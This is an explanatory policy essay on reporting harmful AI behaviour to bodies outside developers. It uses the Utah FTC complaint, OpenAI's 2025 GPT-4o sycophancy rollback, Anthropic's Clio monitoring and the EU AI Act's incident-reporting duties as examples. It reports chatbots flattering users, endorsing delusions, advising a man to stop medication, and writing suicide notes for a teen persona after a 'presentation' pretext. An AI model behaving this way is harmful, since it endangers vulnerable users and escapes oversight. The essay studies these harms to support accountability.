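# Independent channels for reporting harmful AI behavior outside developer control

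## What a harm report is and who can receive it

A harm report is an account of something an AI system did that hurt someone, or could have. In other industries, bodies that didn't make the product have collected such accounts for decades. US pilots send theirs to NASA, doctors and patients report suspected drug reactions to the Food and Drug Administration, and drivers report car defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. People harmed or alarmed by a chatbot can usually report it only to the company that built it. An *outside channel* is one in which a body other than the developer receives the report and keeps the record.

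Such arrangements are still rare for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information available up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

One case will serve as an example throughout. In March 2025 a mother in Utah contacted the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). She said that her son was having a delusional breakdown, and that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She wanted help making it stop. She had not contacted OpenAI, because she could not find a phone number. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* includes her complaint among those the technology news site obtained from the FTC under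 freedom-of-information law. Gizmodo could not verify the complaints because the FTC had blacked out personal details.

### Flaws, hazards, near misses, incidents and complaints

The broadest term is *flaw*. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys twelve reporting systems and presents a new one, defines a flaw as any conditions or behavior that allow a breach of a written or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not harm follows. A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and an *incident* is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* also distinguishes potential danger from actual harm. A *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not, falls between a hazard and an incident.

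*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) arranges these terms as steps toward harm. Suppose, in a case like the Utah one, that a chatbot tends to agree with whatever a user believes, including that his medicine is poison. That tendency is a flaw and a hazard, and a tester could find it before release. Once the company releases the chatbot to the public, people are exposed to the hazard, which Wei and Heim call a "situation". The chatbot then tells a man with a psychotic illness to stop his pills. This is a near miss if his mother sees the screen and persuades him to keep taking them, and an incident if he stops and ends up in hospital.

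When the mother tells somebody about it, she makes a *complaint*, which is a person's statement that something went wrong. A complaint may concern an incident, a flaw, a billing error or a misunderstanding, and the person who makes it often cannot tell which. The real Utah complaint, for example, records the advice the son was getting but not whether he followed it. The mother was describing an incident if a worsening delusion counts as harm, but she may have been describing a near miss if only missed medication counts.

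The definition of an incident determines which events a reporting system accepts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use and finds that they conflict. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes "near harm". The OECD's definition and the EU AI Act's "serious incident" require harm that has already happened, while the "critical safety incident" in California's and New York's laws includes some dangerous behavior before any harm occurs. There is also no agreement on whether one model harming many people in the same way counts as one incident or thousands.

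Leaving out near misses discards a lot of evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused no harm. But Wei and Heim also warn that ordinary product complaints can swamp a safety reporting system that accepts everything. Someone then has to separate the safety reports from complaints such as subscription disputes.

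### What happens to a report

A report passes through roughly six stages before it changes anything: submission, storage, triage, forwarding, pooling with other reports, and action. Published schemes divide the work differently. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists collecting and filing reports, filtering them, and analyzing and responding to them. The finer division is useful here because a developer that controls every stage can stop a report at any of them, sometimes without meaning to.

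People cannot submit a report if they cannot find where to send it. The Utah mother found no telephone number, and many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know of the reporting routes that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic offer. A developer that writes the only form also decides what people can enter in it, and Wei and Heim note that existing forms do not always capture what harm occurred. These forms matter because consumers seldom take a complaint beyond the company. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, people with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time. With a chatbot, the service provider and the manufacturer are often the same company. Automated monitoring cannot make up for missing reports either. In one study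 of generative AI cloud services, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of incidents.

Storage means keeping the report together with its evidence: the transcript, the model version and the time. A *preserved report* is one stored outside the developer's control, with enough evidence for another person to examine it later. A developer with the only copy can delete it or decline to hand it over. It may also have reasons to write little down. Wei and Heim point to research on cybersecurity, where firms that expect lawsuits may deliberately keep less documentation.

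Any open channel needs triage, the sorting of reports by type, urgency and credibility so that each reaches someone who can act. If the developer does the triage, it decides whether its own product is at fault. Wei and Heim recount that during investigations by the US highway safety regulator, carmakers denied that defects existed or that the problems concerned safety, and one of them later recalled cars for exactly the issues the regulator had identified. AI companies may behave better, but they have the same incentive to deny fault.

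Forwarding matters because a report often concerns someone besides its first recipient. The same flaw can affect several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, so whoever finds a flaw has to report it to each company separately. By contrast, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes many kinds of reports through a single contact point and forwards them. It sends reports of chemical spills to the environmental regulator and reports of train accidents to the railroad regulator.

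Pooling is the comparison of many reports over time. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue that an accumulation of similar bad experiences may indicate a problem with the system, even though one person's bad experience need not. A developer is well placed to pool reports about its own product, but it does not see its competitors' reports, and outsiders cannot check its totals or any other figures it publishes about its users. In October 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit, OpenAI disclosed that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users (0.07%) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI has since cautioned that such estimates may change significantly. The figure suggests that the Utah son was far from alone, but it does not show how many of these people the chatbot made worse, and OpenAI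 holds the conversations that might show this.

Action on a harm report can mean a repair, a warning to other users, an audit or a penalty. Only the developer can change the model, but it can also choose to do nothing, and nobody else will know if it alone has the report.

### Three kinds of recipient

Dai and colleagues sort the possible recipients by their relation to the AI system. The developer has the most information, including when it changed the product, and can gather more. But it can also investigate too narrowly or ignore what it finds.

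An organization that uses an AI product can also receive harm reports. A hospital system that has bought an AI tool for writing up appointments can collect its clinicians' reports of mistakes, take them to the maker, and tell staff how to use the tool in the meantime. It cannot change the software itself, but the maker has a reason to respond because it wants to keep the customer. Many users of consumer chatbots have no such intermediary, including the Utah son, who was using ChatGPT on his mother's computer.

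An outside body knows almost nothing beyond what the reports contain. It cannot repair anything, but it can apply pressure through the press or the law. How much pressure it can apply depends on whether it is a regulator, an agency without regulatory powers, or a nonprofit that runs a public database.

Aviation offers a well-known precedent for having a non-regulator receive reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US airlines, but its Aviation Safety Reporting System is run by NASA, which has no authority over them. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim attribute much of its success to this separation between the regulator and the recipient of reports. They also describe a similar scheme that failed. The US railroad regulator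 set it up, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part.

Wei and Heim conclude from such cases that a reporting system can aim at learning, so that the same harm does not recur, or at accountability, and that the two aims tend to require opposite designs. A pilot who fears a fine, for example, will not confess a mistake. But this argument applies to people and companies who report on themselves. A mother who reports a chatbot has no fine to fear and may want somebody else to be fined. For reports from the public, Wei and Heim find that regulators can improve product safety, especially where they can take enforcement action based on the reports.

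### Users, researchers and insiders

The people who report harm differ as much as the recipients do. Users and their relatives know what happened to them, but rarely which model version produced it or why. Their reports can still include incidents that professionals miss. In an emergency-room study that Wei and Heim cite, staff identified most new incidents, but patients and their families reported others.

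Expert researchers can often reproduce a flaw on demand, and they want to know how to disclose it and when they may publish. Forms written for them can be long. One from the research nonprofit MITRE, which Longpre and colleagues examined, has 53 fields, 15 of them required. Most people trying to get help for a relative in crisis would not be able to complete it.

Company insiders may know what the developer knew and when, and they mainly need protection from reprisal. In September 2026 New York's attorney general was inviting AI workers to report unsafe conduct through a confidential portal (Laguerre, 2026, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*). A portal for workers doesn't help the Utah mother, and confidentiality also works differently for insiders than for people like her. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some reporting systems accept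 anonymous or confidential reports to encourage people to come forward. But full anonymity can make a follow-up investigation impossible, and in the Utah case a follow-up call would establish whether the son had stopped his medication.

### Four tests of independence

A channel can be independent of the developer in one respect and dependent on it in another. Four questions separate these respects:

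1. **Who holds the record?** If only the developer has the report and its evidence, everyone else works from what the developer chooses to release.
2. **Who decides whether to investigate?** A body may store thousands of reports and still leave that decision to the company they concern.
3. **Who can compel information?** Logs, model versions and internal test results mostly sit with the developer, and an outsider without legal powers can only ask for them.
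4. **Who can see the result?** The answer may be the person who reported, other developers, the public, or nobody outside the investigation.

The AI Incident Database does well on the first and last of these, since it keeps its own records and publishes them, but it cannot make a company hand over a transcript. In the Utah case, the FTC holds the mother's complaint and can decide for itself whether to pursue it, but the published text contains no transcript, and the public saw it only because a news site asked for it.

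Today, harm reports usually go to the developer first, and defenders of this practice reason that the developer is the one who can fix the product. Five alternatives would involve others besides the developer. The law could require developers to report serious harm to public authorities, as the EU AI Act does. Any user could be allowed to report directly to a regulator. People could also use existing consumer complaint systems, as the Utah mother did. Longpre and colleagues propose a shared disclosure system that can send a single flaw report to every developer and coordinating body it concerns. Dai and colleagues would pool the public's reports about one AI system and look for patterns in them, much as US health agencies do with vaccines.

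## The case for reporting to the developer first

The argument for telling the developer first is that only the developer can fix the product. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, its developer has the conversation log, knows which version of the model produced the answer, and knows what its engineers changed that week. The engineers can rerun the conversation, changing one component at a time until the bad answer goes away, and then release the fix to every user at once. A regulator or nonprofit that received the same complaint would have to ask the developer to do all this.

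Finding the cause of a bad answer can be hard even for the company running the service. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents that Microsoft had recorded in its generative AI services. An unexpected answer might come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse of the service, and the answer alone does not reveal which.

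Anthropic had this difficulty in the spring of 2026, when users of its programming tool, Claude Code, complained for weeks that it had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the complaints had three causes, introduced on March 4, March 26 and April 16. One was a bug that, once a session had been idle for an hour, made the tool discard its earlier reasoning at every turn. Users could see only that the tool had become forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find it. The company said that users who sent reports through the tool's feedback command, or posted reproducible examples, made the repairs possible.

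These faults were in a programming tool and injured no one, but Anthropic began investigating in early March and did not fix the last problem until April 20. Fortune (2026) reported that some users publicly told the company they felt "gaslit" during that time. Still, an outside body would have had little chance of finding that bug.

The argument supports getting a report to the developer quickly, but not making the developer the only recipient, because sending a copy elsewhere would not slow the engineers down.

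### The GPT-4o rollback

The best evidence for reporting to the developer comes from April 2025, when OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's own account. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding back *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

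OpenAI's pre-release tests of the update mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that these users were also more likely to return to the chatbot daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it chose to launch because of the users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

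OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. Some posted comic examples, including one mentioned by Hill and Valentino-DeVries in which ChatGPT wrote that a plan for a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. Dai and colleagues mention more alarming complaints that the chatbot had encouraged people to stop taking their medication and had endorsed conspiracy theories. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

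The episode lasted about five days from release to withdrawal. An outside body probably could not have worked out what had changed so quickly. OpenAI also promised changes that only a developer can make. It said it would test for sycophancy before launches, treat bad behavior as grounds for blocking a launch even when users liked the model, and announce small updates as well as large ones.

The episode is weaker evidence for developers' own reporting channels. OpenAI has said that it was watching early usage and internal signals, "including user feedback", but did not separate formal reports from public posts. In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up. Dai and colleagues credit users who posted about the same problem on Twitter (now X) until OpenAI noticed.

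The rating buttons are the simplest feedback channel a ChatGPT user has, but OpenAI believes that the ratings probably amplified the flattery. Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, have shown the same weakness. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for Claude conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential to do this received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. Users may be very satisfied with a harmful answer, such as one that confirms their belief that they are being persecuted.

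### Complaints that did not spread

Dai and colleagues object that OpenAI's quick response depended on an unusually shareable problem. The flattery seemed to affect everyone, so all kinds of users could post examples, many of them funny or infuriating. Likes and reposts then showed that many people had the same complaint, as a reporting system would have. Posts about a fault that affects a small group, or that takes weeks to appear, don't become popular.

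Dai and colleagues contrast this case with Reddit threads from about the same time, in which people described relatives and partners with severe "spiritual delusions" that ChatGPT appeared to have caused. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the late-April update could not fully explain them. The researchers speculate that long individual stories like these put less pressure on a company than thousands of people visibly agreeing.

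The Utah mother's case fits the slower pattern. She complained to the FTC in March, so the April update cannot explain what ChatGPT had been telling her son. Withdrawing that update may not have helped people like him much. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a late-March release, one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI did not go back further because that would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

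OpenAI had received warnings of its own by then. In March, Altman and other leaders got many strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails and asked colleagues to look into them. About five months later, in August, OpenAI released a less validating default model, GPT-5. That month, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died.

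A defender of developer-first reporting can fairly reply that there was no single update to withdraw, and Dai and colleagues accept that the delusions were probably a harder problem than the flattery. The direct reports were also of some use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe OpenAI as using the emails, online reports and a study it had run with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to work out what was happening. A regulator with the same emails could not have trained a safer model any sooner.

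But the delay was only partly technical. OpenAI's investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The company already had the conversations but did not start searching them for signs of self-harm or psychological distress until later. An outside body with a growing number of similar complaints could at least have asked it to start.

### What developers can find without reports

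Reports would matter less if developers could detect harm on their own. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of monitoring that developers already use. Automated classifiers screen users' messages and the model's answers in real time. Slower, more thorough classifiers then check the flagged exchanges. Other software periodically reviews stored logs for problems that the real-time checks missed.

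Classifiers look for kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to find harms nobody has anticipated. An AI model first summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. The system converts the summaries into numerical representations of their meaning and groups similar ones together. A model then titles and describes each group, and the system arranges the groups in a hierarchy that staff can browse. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. For general research, the system discards groups with too few users to protect privacy. Anthropic removes that restriction for safety work, and authorized staff can trace a suspicious group back to individual accounts.

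Clio has found problems that nobody reported. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a spam operation, which Anthropic shut down. Clio also exposed gaps in the classifiers, which had flagged only 31% of one group of conversations involving fictional roleplay on sensitive themes. A missed flag does not mean the model gave a harmful answer, since it may have refused the request.

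This method can also find conversations in which a chatbot reinforces delusions. Sharma and colleagues used Clio on 1.5 million Claude conversations and found some in which the chatbot had endorsed elaborate stories of persecution, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe potential for the kinds of harm they studied became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell why. This is the best evidence that a developer that chooses to look can discover a slow, private harm without waiting for complaints.

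Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is little use for a single extreme case, because it finds patterns across many conversations, and that it cannot prove a harm is absent. It also has no data on what happens outside the chat. A search of ChatGPT's logs might have found its advice to the Utah son about his medication, but his mother was better placed to know whether he was still taking it.

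Outsiders can now make limited use of the system, which Anthropic has renamed Anthropic Insights. In 2026, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the AI evaluation nonprofit METR design their own studies, each covering roughly 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the researchers were free to publish unwelcome findings but received only descriptions and counts for groups of conversations, never the conversations themselves. Anthropic chose the partners, ran the analyses itself and removed or edited about 2% to 3% of the groups before handing over the results, partly to avoid publicizing ways around its safeguards. That precaution is sensible, but it also makes these studies depend on the developer's cooperation.

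It is hard to say how much harm gets past monitoring. In the Microsoft records that Chen and colleagues examined, which run from June 2020 to February 2024, people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to immature monitoring, since nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. People's reports were also more reliable than automated alerts, with a false alarm rate of 6.6% against 11.0%.

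However, the "people" in this figure include Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers, and most of the incidents were technical failures that had little to do with harm to users. Among the severe incidents that the researchers classified, about half were slow or failing services, and over a third were failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, although users often found these. A monitor can count failed requests much more easily than answers that fed a delusion. The share found by people may therefore be higher for the harms that matter here. The study cannot confirm this, because its records leave out any harm that nobody noticed.

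### What happens when a user reports

An ordinary ChatGPT user can rate an answer or fill in a web form that asks for the type of problem, such as violence and self-harm. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains how to report content in the European Union and covers appeals. Claude users can also rate answers, and Claude Code has a feedback command. Because a rating applies to one answer, it is better suited to reporting a sudden change, like the GPT-4o update, than a delusion that builds over weeks. It also doesn't help a worried relative who isn't part of the conversation.

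The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, tested OpenAI's EU form in September 2025. Its researchers opened a ChatGPT account as "Mimi", a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, and used software that made the account appear to be in Ireland. On September 16 they held two conversations with the chatbot, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. The answers included fictional suicide notes and plans for very low-calorie diets. The next day they picked the 20 most harmful answers and reported each separately under the matching category.

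They then watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks and received one reply, on September 24. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the reply did not identify which report it was answering or address the harmful content. It gave no assurance that OpenAI would train the chatbot to avoid such answers and offered no next step if Mimi wanted to take the matter further.

This is a poor result for a channel whose main advantage is that the developer can act. A child's report about suicide is about as urgent as a report gets, and this one arrived already sorted into the right category. But the test covered only one company and one account. The researchers sometimes got the chatbot to answer by saying the material was for a presentation, so the answers may not be typical of what a distressed child would see. All 20 reports came from the same person on the same day, and OpenAI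 may have meant its single reply to cover them all. CCDH also counted only replies and didn't check whether OpenAI fixed anything. OpenAI could have passed every report to its engineers, but Mimi would have had no way of knowing.

OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to this test, and CCDH does not appear to have repeated it. OpenAI did respond to an earlier CCDH study of ChatGPT's answers to teenagers, published in August 2025. According to Global News, the company said it was still refining how the chatbot responds in sensitive situations.

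### Making developers answer

Some researchers accept that users will go to the developer first and want the law to make it respond. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) proposes such a law for US states. California and New York already require companion chatbots to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, and companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Data & Society, the research institute where Oduro works, has spent more than a year studying people who use chatbots for emotional support, and most of them already knew they were talking to a machine. Oduro would add a compulsory, easy-to-find way to report harmful answers, with deadlines for responding, human review of high-risk complaints and a route for appeals.

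Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) reach a compatible view in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, which compares the rules in Australia, California and New York with OpenAI's voluntary measures. They rate OpenAI's measures as world-leading on unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots but "light on accountability and transparency". They would go beyond requiring particular procedures and give companies a general duty of care toward users.

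Oduro's proposal would fix the most obvious failure in the CCDH test, which was silence, but a deadline alone would not achieve much. The one reply Mimi received resolved nothing, yet it came after seven days and would have met a one-week deadline. A useful rule would also require each reply to identify the report it concerns and explain what the company decided and why. Oduro does not say who would decide which complaints are high-risk and need human review, or who would hear appeals. If the developer hears them, a user who thinks the company wrongly dismissed a complaint can only ask the same company to reconsider.

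## The case for making developers report to authorities under the EU AI Act

Oduro's proposal would make companies answer their users. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI products according to their risk, makes some companies report serious harm to public authorities. Under the Act, a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market is a *provider*.

### The Commission's case

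Article 73 of the Act contains the main reporting duty. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), this duty has four aims: early warning, accountability, quick correction and public trust.

Suppose ambulance services in three countries use the same AI system to rank emergency calls, and it rates strokes as less urgent when the caller has a strong accent. Each service sees a few late ambulances and may blame its own dispatchers. If the provider has to report the injuries, authorities in all three countries must notify the Commission, whose officials can notice that the cases are alike. The authorities can then order a correction before a fourth country buys the system. The Commission also expects people to trust AI more when they know somebody outside the company is checking it.

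Putting this duty on the provider rather than the injured person makes practical sense. The stroke patient probably doesn't know that an AI system ranked the call, while the provider can check its records and repair the system. The duty also works when nobody complains to an authority, and consumers seldom do. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) calls the duty the core of the EU's system for monitoring AI products already on the market.

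The weakness of this arrangement is that the company reports on itself. It is the first to judge whether the harm was serious, whether its product caused the harm and whether the law covers the product. If it answers no to any of these, the authority may never hear of the case.

### What providers must report

Article 73 covers only *high-risk* AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first is certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI components that keep such products safe. The second is systems intended for listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and ranking emergency calls.

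Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction is a *serious incident* if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Many of these terms are vague, and DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports broad criticism from companies trying to build reporting procedures around them. The European Commission's draft guidance makes them more precise. Serious harm to health includes a hospital stay and a psychological illness that stops someone from functioning day to day. Damage to property must leave it unfit for its purpose and exceed 5% of its purchase price. Infrastructure damage is irreversible if, for example, it permanently disables a power substation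 that would take years to replace. The Commission would require a report about fundamental rights only when a system interferes with them significantly and on a large scale, such as when a recruitment system excludes women.

Harm is indirect when something else, often a human decision, comes between the AI system's mistake and the harm. For example, a doctor might give the wrong treatment because an AI system misread a scan, or a bank might refuse a loan because an AI system wrongly marked the applicant as unreliable. Under the draft guidance, the mistake counts as a cause if the harm probably would not have happened without it. The provider must still report harm from misuse that it could reasonably have foreseen, but not harm from a user's wrong and unexpected use.

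If the AI system in the scan example is itself a medical device, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and the patient's injury falls under separate rules for medical devices. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* describes a similar exception for listed high-risk systems whose providers already have equivalent duties under other EU laws. A provider may therefore have to report the same event under two different laws.

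The provider sends its report to the *market surveillance authority*, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the authority seven days to take appropriate measures and requires it to notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. These measures can include recalling the product or banning its sale, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

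Article 73 also protects evidence. A provider must inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. The draft guidance mentions overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. A quick repair can also erase the version that caused the harm. The rule need not delay an urgent repair for long, since the provider does not need the authorities' permission.

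However, the report is the provider's own account of the incident. Article 73 does not require the provider to attach the conversation or other raw evidence, although the provider must cooperate with an authority that investigates. It also does not require anyone to send the injured person a copy of the report.

The Act required the European Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template that September and took comments until 7 November. It still listed the guidance as in preparation when it proposed changes to the Act later that month, and it does not appear to have published a final version since.

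### When the clock starts

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. If someone has died, suspicion of a causal link is enough to require an immediate report. The final deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days after it becomes aware of a death. It is 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for a *widespread infringement*, meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

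Article 73 does not define "aware", but the better reading is that the final deadline for reporting a serious incident begins when the provider learns of serious harm that its product may have caused. The law sets this deadline "in any event", in addition to the duty to report once the provider finds a likely cause, and the deadline would add little if it began only after the provider had found one. A provider could argue that, because a serious incident is by definition one that led to harm, it is not aware of one until it knows that its product was a cause. Under that reading, the deadline might never begin for a company that heard about an injury and chose not to investigate.

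On that reading, a user's complaint to the company can start the reporting period if it describes serious harm and connects it to the product. Article 73 does not require the information to come from a professional or through a particular channel. MDCG 2023-3, an EU document on the rules for medical devices, is a useful comparison because the draft guidance takes its examples of serious health harm from it. Under that document, a manufacturer counts as aware once any employee or representative receives information about a possible incident.

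The provider's complaint form can therefore affect whether the law works. A thumbs-down rating would not make a provider aware of a serious incident, because it does not describe what happened to the user. Neither would a form with no space to mention a hospital stay. It is less clear whether a provider counts as aware if a message about the hospital stay sits unread for a month. Letting the provider benefit from not reading its messages would seem strange, but Article 73 does not expressly rule it out.

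The deadlines can also run from when a *deployer* becomes aware of a serious incident. Freshfields explain that, under the draft guidance, the deployer must inform the provider within 24 hours, and takes on the provider's reporting duties if it cannot reach the provider. But the definition of a deployer reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. An ambulance service is a deployer, but the Utah son using ChatGPT at home would not be, so his knowledge would not start the deadlines and nobody would have the deployer's duties.

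### When Article 73 applies

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Some guides to the Act, including artificialintelligenceact.eu, are therefore misleading when they say that Article 73 came into force on 2 August 2026.

The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and most of the duties attached to those systems, but it did not change the date for Article 73. The postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. Article 73 has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that would make a system high-risk do not apply yet. This implies that no provider has to file an Article 73 report before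 December 2027. The Omnibus does not state this, so an authority could argue otherwise. But the Slovenian regulator AKOS takes a similar view in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, which describes the legal framework for high-risk systems as postponed to 2027 or 2028.

Many older systems will be exempt from the duty even then. The Act will apply to a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date only if the provider later makes significant changes to its design. A recruitment tool launched in early 2027 and never significantly changed could therefore remain exempt indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities, such as one made for a public ambulance service, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption may matter less for products built on language models because their developers change them often, although not every update will count as a significant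 change in design.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. If a company makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, it generally reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The AI Office then passes the relevant information to a national authority. For these systems, the Office can also order the company to keep data and documents, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's own account.

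### The duty for the most powerful models

Article 55 already imposes a separate reporting duty on the companies behind the most widely used chatbots. It covers *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, meaning models powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model may belong in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duty applies to the underlying model, while Article 73 covers finished products, such as a recruitment tool that uses the model.

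Article 55 requires these providers to track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also inform national authorities where appropriate. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. A company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 55, but has to show in some other way that it reports quickly enough. The deadlines largely match those in Article 73:

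| Event | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

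Under the Code, the deadline for a company's first report runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The updates are useful because the cause of a model's behavior may still be unclear after two weeks, as it was with the Claude Code complaints.

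The Commission has published a separate template for these reports. The template makes clear that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This removes one reason not to report, although a company may still worry that the report will lead to an investigation.

### An injury involving a chatbot

Suppose a 20-year-old man in Ireland talks to a general-purpose chatbot about self-harm for several weeks, and the chatbot encourages him. He injures himself and spends four days in hospital. His sister finds the conversation and sends it to the company with a description of what happened.

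The injury is serious under the draft guidance because it put him in hospital. But Article 73 does not apply, because a general-purpose chatbot is not a regulated product and its provider does not intend it for one of the listed high-risk uses. Neither the severity of the injury nor the postponement changes this classification, so Article 73 would not cover the same injury in 2028 either.

If the company sold the chatbot as a treatment for depression, the chatbot could be a medical device and therefore high-risk. The company would still report the injury under the medical-device rules, because Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental rights.

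Article 55 probably applies if the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk. The company learns of both the injury and the chatbot's part in it from the sister's message. If the company has signed the Code, it then has 15 days to report to the AI Office. It would have 10 days if her brother had died.

The company could still argue that the man was already in distress and would have hurt himself anyway. The draft guidance on indirect harm doesn't settle this, because it was written for high-risk systems and its examples involve doctors, banks and employers who relied on an AI system's mistake. Latham & Watkins suggests that companies with duties under both articles can use the guidance as a reference point. The question would then be whether the injury would probably have happened without the chatbot's encouragement. The sister's transcript helps, but it cannot show what her brother would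 have done without the conversation.

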